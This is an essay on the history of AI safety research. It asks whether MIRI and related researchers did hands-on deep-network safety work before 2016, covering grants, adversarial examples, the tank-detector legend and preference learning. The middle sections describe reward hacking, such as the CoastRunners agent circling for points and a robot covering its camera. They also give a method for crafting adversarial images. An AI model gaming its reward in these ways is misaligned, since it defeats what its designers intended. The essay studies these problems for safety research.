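Ng led AI research at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and Amodei worked in his laboratory in California. At the end of 2015 Amodei was listed first on a paper about Deep Speech 2, a deep network that learned to transcribe both English and Mandarin. This was large-scale, hands-on work, but it addressed the accuracy of speech recognition rather than AI risk.

In June 2015, Chris Olah, then an intern at Google, and two engineers there published *Inceptionism*, a blog post about what image-recognition networks had learned. They started with an image of random noise and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise a trained network's confidence that the image showed, for example, a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The network had presumably been trained on so many photographs of people lifting dumbbells that it treated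 the arm as part of the object.

A network that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons is a safety problem, because it may fail when circumstances change. On that view, Olah and his colleagues did hands-on safety work in 2015. But they presented it as a way to visualise networks and check what the networks had learned, and the clearest early evidence of Olah's concern about risk is from 2016.

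### The 2015 safety grants

If other people had been doing hands-on safety work before 2016, the first large round of AI safety grants would probably show signs of it. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced on 1 July that FLI would fund 37 research teams out of almost 300 applicants. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project provided the money, about $7 million over three years, and most projects were to start by September.

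The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes 34 of the 37 projects, and three of those descriptions mention neural or deep networks. One of the three projects without a description was Heather Roff's study of human control over AI-driven weapons, which the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* mentions. Even if the other two were both about deep networks, the total would be five out of 37.

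Only one of the three made deep networks its subject. In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, Fuxin Li proposed a $121,642 study of image networks. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs will still answer "cat" or "dog" when shown a fish. Li planned to estimate how far a new image was from the kind of data the network handled well, and to use that distance to judge how much to trust the answer. A robot could then avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when its vision was probably wrong. He also wanted to learn why training succeeds, and to reduce the months of manual tuning it often required. In the institute's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (2017), Li describes the aim as making a network aware of what kind of data it has seen.

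Kaj Sotala had the closest connection to MIRI, where he was a research associate. MIRI had announced an earlier paper of his, which argued that the brain may form concepts using a fairly small set of rules, and that an AI using similar rules might learn concepts like ours. He planned to use the $20,000 recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* to review the literature and try existing deep learning methods on moral concepts. His next paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, instead argued from psychology and reinforcement learning theory that values are mental representations of what the brain has learned to find rewarding. It proposes a definition, so it does not count as hands-on work.

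The third project, Seth Herd's, received $98,400, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems*. Herd's team was testing a neural network model of human motivation in a very simple environment to see whether its motivations or concepts would change as it learned. An agent that values people's company, for example, might keep that value but apply it to something else if its concept of a person shifted. This was an experiment on a safety question, but the network was a model of how the brain makes decisions, and nothing in the project's description suggests that it was a deep network like AlexNet.

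The three grants total about $240,000, less than 4 per cent of the money. This comparison is a little unfair because many of the other projects were about law, economics or education. FLI had expected roughly half of the money to go to computer science, and the three grants would be about 7 per cent of that half.

Counting descriptions can miss some work. Percy Liang proposed machine learning that would fail gracefully and did not mention neural networks. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), his team later developed a way to trace a model's prediction back to individual training examples, a method that also applies to deep networks. Another proposal cited the success of learning algorithms at Atari games as a reason to worry about harmful side effects, but did not propose training a deep network. However, the results published up to late 2016 are consistent with the count. None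 of the 43 publications FLI selected from the programme refers to neural or deep networks in its title. The selection includes the CIRL paper, the paper on interruptible agents and several pieces of mathematical logic from MIRI.

Before 2016, people connected with AI risk research did almost no hands-on work on safety questions. The best candidate for such work is Li's project, which had been running for about four months by the end of 2015. He proposed it to a funder concerned about AI risk, but his description is about unreliable image recognition, and he may well have wanted to study that problem anyway. Other researchers had already published experiments on how easily networks could be fooled, without any apparent connection to AI risk.

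### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

By June 2016 Amodei had moved to Google, where he and Olah worked with four others on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The other authors included Paul Christiano, a Berkeley graduate student who had written about how to control advanced AI, and John Schulman of OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory founded the previous December. Their subject was accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine learning system did not intend. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

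- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not lost phones, and its owner has no time to check each item.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
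- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean a factory, and some of its habits are dangerous in an office.

The paper reviews earlier research and suggests what to try next, including versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box attached to ordinary reinforcement learning environments. It contains no experiments on deep networks. In effect it was a plan for class 3 work, written by people who knew how to carry it out. Krueger says that the paper and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference helped give the subject some legitimacy.

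The two groups also had much more contact that summer. MIRI and FHI held a series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, with more than 50 participants from 25 institutions. Krueger and another researcher from Montreal took part, as did someone from Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Two days after *Concrete Problems* appeared, Jacob Steinhardt, one of its authors, and MIRI's Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor ran a workshop on reliable machine learning at a leading conference. The topics included classifiers that resist attack and reinforcement learners that account for risk.

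Leike attended two of the Berkeley workshops. He had written *On the Computability of AIXI* with Hutter, and by 2016 he had a post at FHI. That year he and two MIRI researchers published *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a class 1 paper about idealised agents that have to predict one another. If each agent's hypotheses include only simpler agents, none of them can correctly predict an opponent as complicated as itself, and the paper constructs a class of agents large enough to avoid this. Leike then moved to DeepMind, and by June 2017, just outside the period, he had co-authored a paper with Christiano, Legg and Amodei about training deep networks from human judgements. He went from uncomputable agents to deep networks in about a year, so his background in theory was not much of an obstacle, although one unusually capable researcher is not a good guide to what others could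 have done.

### The CoastRunners boat

The first clear case of hands-on safety work by any of the five came at the end of the period. On 21 December 2016, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, Jack Clark and Amodei, who had by then joined OpenAI, described training a reinforcement learning agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players are supposed to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. They do not mention the agent's architecture, but it was almost certainly a deep network, because agents in Universe, the software they used, generally learned from the pixels on the screen, as the Atari agents did.

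The agent's reward was its score in CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress towards the finish. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

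Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each target is worth 10 points, the course has 15 targets, and a boat can circle the lagoon six times, hitting three targets per lap, in the time it takes to finish the race. Racing then earns 150 points and circling earns 6 × 3 × 10 = 180, so an agent rewarded for points does better by circling.

DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's behavior as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal that it would otherwise reach too rarely to learn from. These rewards are harmless if they only measure progress. For example, a boat might gain ten points for each buoy it passed in the right direction and lose ten for each one in the wrong direction, so a full circle would add up to zero, ignoring discounting. The targets in CoastRunners only added points, so the boat could keep raising its score by circling.

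OpenAI was using the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, not to study misbehaviour, and Clark and Amodei learned about the problem by watching the agent play. Ring and Orseau had mentioned a robot that drives in circles five years earlier, but they had made up their example, whereas nobody at OpenAI had arranged the targets to trick the agent. This is the kind of learning from practice that critics say AI risk researchers missed. Clark and Amodei also drew a conclusion specific to networks. They suggested that an agent might infer a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that if a network inferred the reward, inputs that fooled it could produce high rewards for something nobody wanted.

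### Whether company staff count

Legg, Amodei and Olah all worked for companies or laboratories that were trying to build more capable AI, and a critic could argue that they are not the people accused. Critics usually accuse those who developed the case for AI risk, mainly at MIRI and FHI, of not testing their ideas against real networks. DeepMind would probably have built its Atari agent even if Legg had never worried about extinction. Amodei and Olah had trained networks before they published anything prominent on safety, so one could see them as deep learning researchers who came to the subject late and brought the experience it lacked, which would support the critics.

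However, Legg discussed AI risk on LessWrong in 2011, before MIRI published most of its mathematical papers. The institutions also overlapped, since Armstrong at FHI wrote about interruptible agents with Orseau at DeepMind, and Leike moved from FHI to DeepMind. People who wanted to train large networks often had to join a company. If they stopped counting as AI risk researchers when they joined, the stronger charge would be true by definition.

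It seems fairest to include anyone from the date when they showed concern about the risk, wherever they worked. That includes Legg from 2011, and Amodei and Olah from June 2016 at the latest. Including them is a good answer to the claim that nobody worried about AI risk had experience with deep networks. It is a much weaker defense of MIRI, since none of the five was on its staff, and it adds only one clear safety experiment, which OpenAI published ten days before the end of 2016.

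## Whether hands-on safety work was possible, and why theory was chosen

Before 2016, AI risk researchers did almost no safety experiments on deep networks. This counts against them only if useful experiments were possible and they had no better use for their effort. The first condition is fairly easy to check, because researchers with no apparent interest in AI risk ran several suitable experiments in 2013 and 2014. The reasons for choosing theory are harder to judge, because some come from people looking back years later.

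### Experiments on networks in 2013 and 2014

AlexNet gives an idea of the hardware and time needed to train a leading network. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it in five to six days on two GTX 580s, which were graphics cards for video games. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, so they put half the network on each. They published their code and wrote that all their experiments suggested they could get better results simply by waiting for faster cards and larger datasets.

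A year later, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a similar network at New York University to see what its internal features responded to. They gave the trained network an image, picked one active feature and set every other feature in that layer to zero. They then ran the layers in reverse, back to pixels, to produce a picture of what had activated the feature. One step has no exact reverse, because the network keeps only the largest value in each small region, so they recorded where each of those values had come from and put it back in the same place.

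Features in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the fourth to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also moved a grey square across an image and recorded how the network's output changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". This tests whether a network is recognising an object or only its surroundings, and in their examples it was recognising the object.

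Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. They used a standard optimisation method to adjust the pixels, with a penalty for large changes. This worked on every network they studied and every image they tried. For example, AlexNet labelled several different photographs "ostrich" after changes that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

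The effect carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They made adversarial examples for one network, enlarged the changes somewhat and showed the images to the other, which got 43 per cent of them wrong. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only 2.7 per cent. Each network had two hidden layers of 100 units and about 89,000 weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

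Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose someone may change each input to a unit by at most ε (epsilon). The most effective change raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the unit's total rises by

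ε · m · n

AlexNet takes 150,528 numbers as its input. If a single unit were connected to all of them with weights of size 0.01, changing each input by 0.007 in the direction that increases the unit's total would raise that total by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03. A network with many inputs can therefore be very sensitive to a change that is tiny at every pixel, as long as its units behave roughly linearly. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the opposite property, the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

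The explanation also led to a faster method of making adversarial examples:

change to the image = ε · sign(slope of the loss with respect to each pixel)

Backpropagation can calculate this slope for pixels as easily as for weights, so one pass through the network is enough. With this method, Goodfellow and colleagues made a digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. When they included new adversarial examples throughout training, the error rate fell to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise hardly helped. The improved network was still overconfident, averaging 81.4 per cent confidence in its remaining mistakes.

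Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that meant nothing to people but that a network would label with confidence. They used a slightly modified, trained copy of AlexNet that came with a free software package. Their program kept the highest-scoring image it had found for each of the 1,000 categories. It repeatedly made random changes to one of these images and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher in any category than the image saved for that category, the program replaced the saved image.

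The method mostly failed with images that looked like television static. After 20,000 generations their median confidence was about 22 per cent, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99 per cent. Images with regular patterns reached a median of 88 per cent after 5,000 generations. Some had a visible connection to their category, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get recognisable pictures and had not been trying to fool the network.

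| Work | Networks | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | AlexNet, trained from scratch | Five to six days on two GTX 580s |
| Zeiler and Fergus, November 2013 | A variant of AlexNet, trained from scratch | About 12 days on one GTX 580 |
| Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | Small digit networks, AlexNet, and a network with about a billion weights | Not stated, but the search for adversarial examples was slow |
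| Goodfellow and colleagues, December 2014 | Digit networks and several others | Not stated; one backpropagation pass for each altered image |
| Nguyen and colleagues, December 2014 | Downloaded networks, retrained for one experiment | Not stated; up to 20,000 generations of images |

A small organisation could have afforded most of this. Zeiler and Fergus used about as much computing as AlexNet had needed, and Nguyen and colleagues, at the University of Wyoming and Cornell, did no training for their main experiment. Skill was probably a bigger obstacle than money. Szegedy and Zaremba's colleagues included Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, and many of the others worked at Google. MIRI would have had to hire different people or spend a year or two training its existing staff.

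All four studies after AlexNet are class 3 work and bear on whether a network can be trusted, which is a safety question. Their authors mostly presented them as research on machine vision, though Nguyen and colleagues warned about security cameras and driverless cars. Hands-on safety work was therefore possible by the end of 2014, and people who were not worried about catastrophe were already doing some of it.

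### Opacity as a reason to avoid networks

Yudkowsky's objection to neural networks is older than any of these experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft chapter for a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, he argued that users could not tell how neural networks reached decisions, and that the people who had improved the networks over several decades had not been thinking about long-term safety. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times and still keep exactly the same goal, and he thought the most powerful methods of the time were basically incompatible with this.

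He returned to the subject in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a blog post of 17 November 2008, complaining that people treated logic and neural networks as two opposing sides when they were only two designs out of many. He explained backpropagation correctly and admired how well it worked on a wide range of problems. He thought a neural network was easier to analyse than a program full of logical statements, because more of the network's work happened inside the computer, where he could examine it. But he pointed out that networks had been around for about thirty years without producing general intelligence.

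In a published reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen mentions a harsher comment by Yudkowsky, that the people who first expected neural networks to be intelligent were engaged in "wishful thinking". So Yudkowsky understood how networks learned and was sceptical of the claims made for them. The charge against him concerns his experience of what happens when someone runs the algorithm. A critic cannot fairly accuse him of not knowing the algorithm itself.

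In a forum comment from about 2023, Gwern Branwen defended Yudkowsky, saying he had never denied that neural networks could work. According to Branwen, Yudkowsky's main objection was that networks were black boxes, and that making one safe enough to trust with great power would be far harder than doing the same with a system designed to be mathematically tractable. Branwen thought this was still true and quoted Neel Nanda, who researches what happens inside networks, as saying that nobody yet knew how they worked.

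The early experiments give this view some support. Zeiler and Fergus found features that people could interpret, but Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units were about as interpretable as individual units. Examining a network one unit at a time was therefore unlikely to be enough to understand it.

However, opacity is a reason not to build a powerful AI out of neural networks, and it is a reason not to study them only if one expects other people to avoid them too. If others were going to use neural networks anyway, the networks' opacity made research into how they worked more urgent. Zeiler and Fergus had almost the same complaint as Yudkowsky, that nobody understood why these networks performed so well, and they responded by building a tool for looking inside. MIRI's alternative could help only if somebody found a more transparent design and persuaded the leading developers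 to use it. Bensinger later acknowledged, in his exchange with Cannell, that MIRI did not expect this to happen.

### The story of the tank detector

Yudkowsky's 2006 draft illustrates the danger of neural networks with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a network to detect camouflaged tanks, so they took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tested it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

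Yudkowsky used the story of the tank detector to criticise Hibbard, who had proposed that machines should learn to predict human happiness and treat those predictions as their values. Yudkowsky thought a machine trained on examples of smiling people might come to value tiny pictures of smiles. Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, presumably because a reinforcement learner continues to get feedback after its initial training.

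Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story "may be apocryphal", since he had been unable to find a first-hand report. Branwen later searched much further and collected versions going back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s. The versions disagreed about many details, including which army was involved and what the network had actually learned, as one would expect of an urban legend. Branwen concluded that the incident had probably never happened. The story most likely began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard about some early research on recognising tanks and asked whether the pictures with tanks differed from the others in some other way. Over the years, people seem to have turned his question into a story about something that had happened.

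Someone who had heard only the tank story would have been right to worry that networks pick up on an object's surroundings. The fifth-layer feature that responded to grass and the dumbbells with arms attached in *Inceptionism* are real examples of this.

But a story like this doesn't show how often the problem occurs, whether more data would fix it, or how to detect it before the system is used. Zeiler and Fergus's grey square would help with detection. Someone with a tank detector could use it to cover the tank in each photograph and check whether the network still classified the image as "tank". If it did, it was using something else in the image. By late 2013 an AI risk researcher could have run this test on a real network and reported how often it relied on the background. AI risk writers who repeated the legend after that were using secondhand knowledge when better evidence was available.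 Branwen also thought the story exaggerated a real problem, and recommended using documented cases instead.

### Foundations first

Another argument for theory does not depend on one's opinion of neural networks. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares proposed looking for parts of the problem that nobody could solve even under much easier conditions, such as unlimited computing power. He argued that if researchers could not say what program they would run on an infinitely fast computer, they probably did not understand what they were trying to build.

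Soares used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must have a person hidden inside, because he did not think a pure machine could play chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could choose moves by searching through possible continuations. With unlimited computing power, this method would play perfectly. It took another 47 years for the computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but after Shannon's paper programmers knew what ideal method they were trying to approximate.

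Yudkowsky later made a similar point about MIRI's use of formal logic, saying that MIRI did not expect advanced AI to be a logical system. When a problem contained several deep difficulties, MIRI's researchers assumed away all but one so that they could study that one properly. For example, an AI that improves itself has to decide whether to trust a successor that reasons as well as it does, or better. Logic let them state this problem clearly enough for several people to work on it.

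This is a good reason to do some theory, and MIRI gave it at the time. It also explains why AlexNet's success did not make MIRI change course, since the questions were supposed to be the same for any kind of AI. But chess may be a misleading example. Its rules are complete, so people could precisely define a perfect player long before anyone could build a good one. Nobody has written down a comparable definition of a picture of a cat, and AlexNet learned to recognise cats without one. If human values are similarly hard to define, there may be no ideal solution to write down first.

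Theory can also miss problems that appear only in trained systems. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with mathematics that fits in a paragraph, but only after Szegedy and colleagues had found them in trained networks. Studying an idealised learner like AIXI would not have drawn anyone's attention to the problem.

*Logical or Connectionist AI?* gives another argument for starting theoretical work early. Yudkowsky counted 17 years from the first trainable network of the 1950s to backpropagation, although he thought the idea was obvious in hindsight and might have taken a few hours to find. He concluded that it was foolish to postpone safety theory because AI was thirty years away, since even simple mathematical progress can take decades. One commenter objected that a similar problem would now take less time because there were many more researchers, with faster computers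 and better access to each other's work. Yudkowsky's argument supports starting early on any safety research that might be slow, including experiments.

### Expectations about deep learning

In his comment, Branwen also offers an excuse for Yudkowsky's poor forecast. Branwen was interested in neural networks in 2008 and remembered them as unimpressive. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who promoted his own laboratory's work enthusiastically, had little to show beyond handwriting recognition. Branwen thought networks could obviously reach human-level intelligence in principle, because the brain is one, but almost everyone expected it to take a very long time. He named Legg as the one exception, and thought even Legg had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since he relied heavily on neuroscience discoveries that turned out to matter little.

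Someone replied by citing a lecture that Geoffrey Hinton gave at Google in 2007. Hinton had trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a few dozen numbers and then reconstruct them. The network did not need labels, so it could learn from a great deal of data. A second, small network then learned to match the compressed versions with the right digits. The person who cited the lecture had found this very promising at the time and thought it was the first real leap in the technology for decades, though this was also a memory from many years later.

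Branwen convincingly explains what people did in 2008. A small institute could reasonably decide not to specialise in a method that most of the field considered a disappointment. By the end of 2012, however, AlexNet had won a major contest with a top-five error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the second-best entry. An online course was enough to make Krueger change both his timeline and his career that winter. MIRI was turning from outreach to mathematical research at about the same time, so it chose its technical programme as the evidence was changing. An expectation formed in 2008 would explain MIRI's choice of theory but would not justify it well.

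### Weak models

In McLean's 2024 interviews, Hubinger defended MIRI's early focus on theory. He argued that the models available at the time were not good enough for useful empirical work on alignment, so theory was the best option MIRI had. People have replied in forum discussions that some experiments were possible years before the field attempted them.

Both sides have a point, because they are probably thinking of different experiments. Nobody in 2014 could have tested whether a network would deceive its supervisors about its plans, since no network had plans in any meaningful sense. The Atari agent had no representation of its off switch. If those were the questions that mattered, experiments on image classifiers would have been a distraction. But people could already study whether a network used the right features, whether its confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong, and whether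 it could get a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Neural networks produced by HyperNEAT had exploited design flaws in Atari games by 2013, and OpenAI's boat-racing agent did something similar three years later, though neither system had anything like human intelligence.

Hubinger could also argue that results from weak models might not carry over to stronger ones, and one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments supports him. After finding images that fooled a network, they retrained it with those images as a new category and tried to fool it again. They repeated this 15 times with the small digit network, and the later versions were as easy to fool as the first. With the larger image network, one round reduced the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. A researcher who had tried only digits would have concluded that this defence was useless. Nguyen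 and colleagues suspected that the patterned images were easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

This is a reason to be careful about generalising from small networks, but results about idealised agents might also fail to carry over, and AIXI differs from a modern network far more than a small network does. Experimenters also learn skills that remain useful as models improve. Hubinger's argument works best as a defence of MIRI's first decade and is much weaker for the years after 2013.

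### The risk of speeding up AI

AI risk researchers also had a reason to avoid hands-on work even if it was possible and informative. If powerful AI was dangerous and nobody knew how to make it safe, work that brought it closer could do harm. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing safety faster than dangerous capabilities. Theoretical work, such as proofs about uncomputable agents, seemed unlikely to help anyone build powerful AI.

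The early studies show that this concern had some basis. Zeiler and Fergus looked inside AlexNet and noticed that its first layer was missing some kinds of detail and its second contained visual artefacts. They made the first-layer filters smaller, from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and moved them in steps of two pixels instead of four. The changed network classified images better than AlexNet. Adversarial training had a similar side effect. It reduced a digit network's error on ordinary images from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, and a larger network trained this way averaged 0.78 per cent. A safety researcher who published either result would have helped other people build better networks.

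But these were small improvements in a field where many groups at universities and large companies were already competing to build better networks. Another small group would hardly have changed the pace. Safety researchers could also have chosen topics that were less likely to improve performance, or kept a result private if it seemed dangerous. In 2018, MIRI made most of its new research private by default. The concern about speeding up AI is therefore a reason to be selective about experiments rather than to do none, unless one thinks that even very small accelerations outweigh what experiments could teach.

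### Reasons then and later

The written evidence suggests that MIRI had not considered all these reasons before choosing theory, although its supporters have sometimes presented them together as if it had. Yudkowsky had made the argument from opacity by 2006 and the argument from slow mathematical progress by 2008. Muehlhauser and Salamon published their concern about dangerous progress in 2012. Soares set out the case for foundations in 2015, after the mathematical programme had begun, but he was describing how MIRI chose its problems, and there is little reason to doubt him.

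By contrast, Hubinger's claim about weak models and Branwen's account of low expectations both date from the 2020s. Branwen's account is still good evidence of motive, because Yudkowsky's 2008 posts show the same low expectations. Hubinger's claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence of why MIRI chose theory. If MIRI had wanted to experiment and found the models too weak, it would probably have left some trace, such as a failed project or a plan to try again with better networks.

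Temperament and training probably mattered too, although people rarely give them as reasons. MIRI attracted people who were good at mathematics and philosophy, and they chose problems that suited them. This is common in research and does not make the problems bad, but it is a reason to be a little suspicious when an organization concludes that the work its staff already liked is also the best way to reduce AI risk.

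### MIRI's machine learning agenda

In 2016 MIRI tried to bring its research closer to machine learning. About a month after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Critch released an agenda called *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They assumed that future AI might resemble the learning systems of the day but be much more capable, and asked how to keep such systems aligned with their operators' interests. One of their eight topics was how to get a system to notice when its training data leave a question open, which would have been useful for the tank detector. Another was how a supervisor could judge the work of a system more capable than itself.

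Another topic was mild optimisation, or getting a system to achieve a goal without pursuing it to an extreme. Taylor had already proposed a partial solution called a quantiliser. It starts with a safe way of choosing actions at random, such as imitating what people usually do. It then ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If q is one tenth, and one in every 1,000 ordinary actions would be a disaster, the quantiliser's chance of causing a disaster is at most one in 100. A maximiser could pick the disastrous action every time if that action had the highest score.

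The guarantee applies to any system that can sample and rank actions, including one that contains a deep network. But it is a theorem, and the agenda, like *Concrete Problems*, surveyed problems and reported no experiments. The main difference was that several of the people who wrote *Concrete Problems* worked at laboratories that trained networks every day and soon began doing experiments, while MIRI's agenda led to some further theory but no well-known experiment on a deep network. By the end of 2017 the agenda's main researchers had left or moved on to other work, and MIRI had largely put it aside.

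The agenda shows that by 2016 MIRI thought machine learning might well lead to advanced AI and was prepared to choose problems accordingly. This makes it harder to argue that low expectations of machine learning or the weakness of existing models explain the lack of hands-on work that year. MIRI apparently still believed it was best suited to theory.

### Dewey's assessment

By 2017 Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the value learner in 2011, was responsible for technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders. That July he published his thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" research, the main part of its theoretical work. The research aimed to find complete formal accounts of things like reasoning under uncertainty and making decisions, so that designers could be confident an advanced AI would do them correctly.

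Dewey thought such accounts would be valuable if MIRI found them and developers could use them. But he doubted they would apply to the systems people were likely to build, since successful AI methods had generally not come from theories of this kind. He was also concerned that few AI researchers outside MIRI found the work convincing. He saw more promise in training systems to reason by learning from people, which Christiano was working on and which was much closer to ordinary machine learning. Still, he thought highly of MIRI's staff and believed the work deserved some support, partly because he might be wrong.

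Dewey's opinion is worth more than most retrospective criticism because he had done class 1 work himself, understood MIRI's arguments well, and wrote when the results of its choice were still uncertain. He was also judging as a funder which research to support next, and a project can be a weaker choice for new funding without having been a mistake to start. He objected less to the existence of the theory than to how much of its hope the field placed in it, as did the critic on LessWrong who called MIRI's approach a reasonable bet for one team.

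## Whether inverse reinforcement learning shaped how networks are trained

Training systems to learn from people, the research Dewey favoured in 2017, soon became ordinary practice. AI companies now train chatbots partly on a reward learned from human judgements, and IRL also learns a reward from people. A defender of the early theory could therefore argue that IRL was the first stage of today's methods, even though most of the early papers used no deep networks. The best place to check this claim is the 2017 paper that brought the modern method to deep networks, in which Christiano and his co-authors explained what they had taken from earlier work.

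### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or put into a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. They used one deep network to choose actions and another, the reward model, to predict the reward for each step. Three processes run at the same time:

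- The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
- A program selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.
- Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers so far, leaving out the pairs that she could not compare.

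Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The reward model then predicts her choice with the formula

P(first clip preferred) = e^(R₁) / ( e^(R₁) + e^(R₂) )

If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability given to her actual answer. It is 0.31 if she prefers the first clip and 1.31 if she prefers the second, so a surprising answer changes the network's weights more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71. This assumption matters most when the difference looks obvious, because it limits the loss from a careless answer. If the sums differ by 10, that loss is about 3 instead of 10.

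Comparisons remove one of the ambiguities of IRL. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities for any behaviour, but with comparisons it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either option in every pair, which someone with consistent preferences will soon contradict. Another ambiguity remains, because adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes none of the predictions. The researchers therefore shifted the rewards to average zero.

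People, mostly contractors, made 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. At three to five seconds each, this took between half an hour and five hours. The agents never saw the true reward, but on the robotics tasks they did nearly as well as agents trained on it.

The results on the seven Atari games that DeepMind had used in 2013 were more mixed. In Enduro, a racing game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent could not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results with human feedback come from single runs. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, and members of the team gave the feedback themselves for it and for two of the standard robotics tasks.

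Two groups also fixed problems with learned rewards by continuing to learn the reward while the agent trained. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept repeating the same rally. The reward model had learned only part of what the game rewards. Finn and colleagues had a similar problem in 2016, when their robot poured badly using a cost function it had learned earlier.

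The study is clearly hands-on work on a safety question, but it came about six months after the period that the charge covers.

### What the method took from earlier work

Christiano and colleagues mention inverse reinforcement learning at the start as a method that does not solve their problem, because it needs demonstrations. They write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and others, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. None of these three papers came from AI risk research.

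In *APRIL*, the earlier of the two Akrour papers, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had also learned a reward from human comparisons and then optimised it. Both papers dealt with much simpler problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by a programmer. Their human judges compared whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, and so collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. Wilson's group had also used clips, but a computer model supplied the "human" answers.

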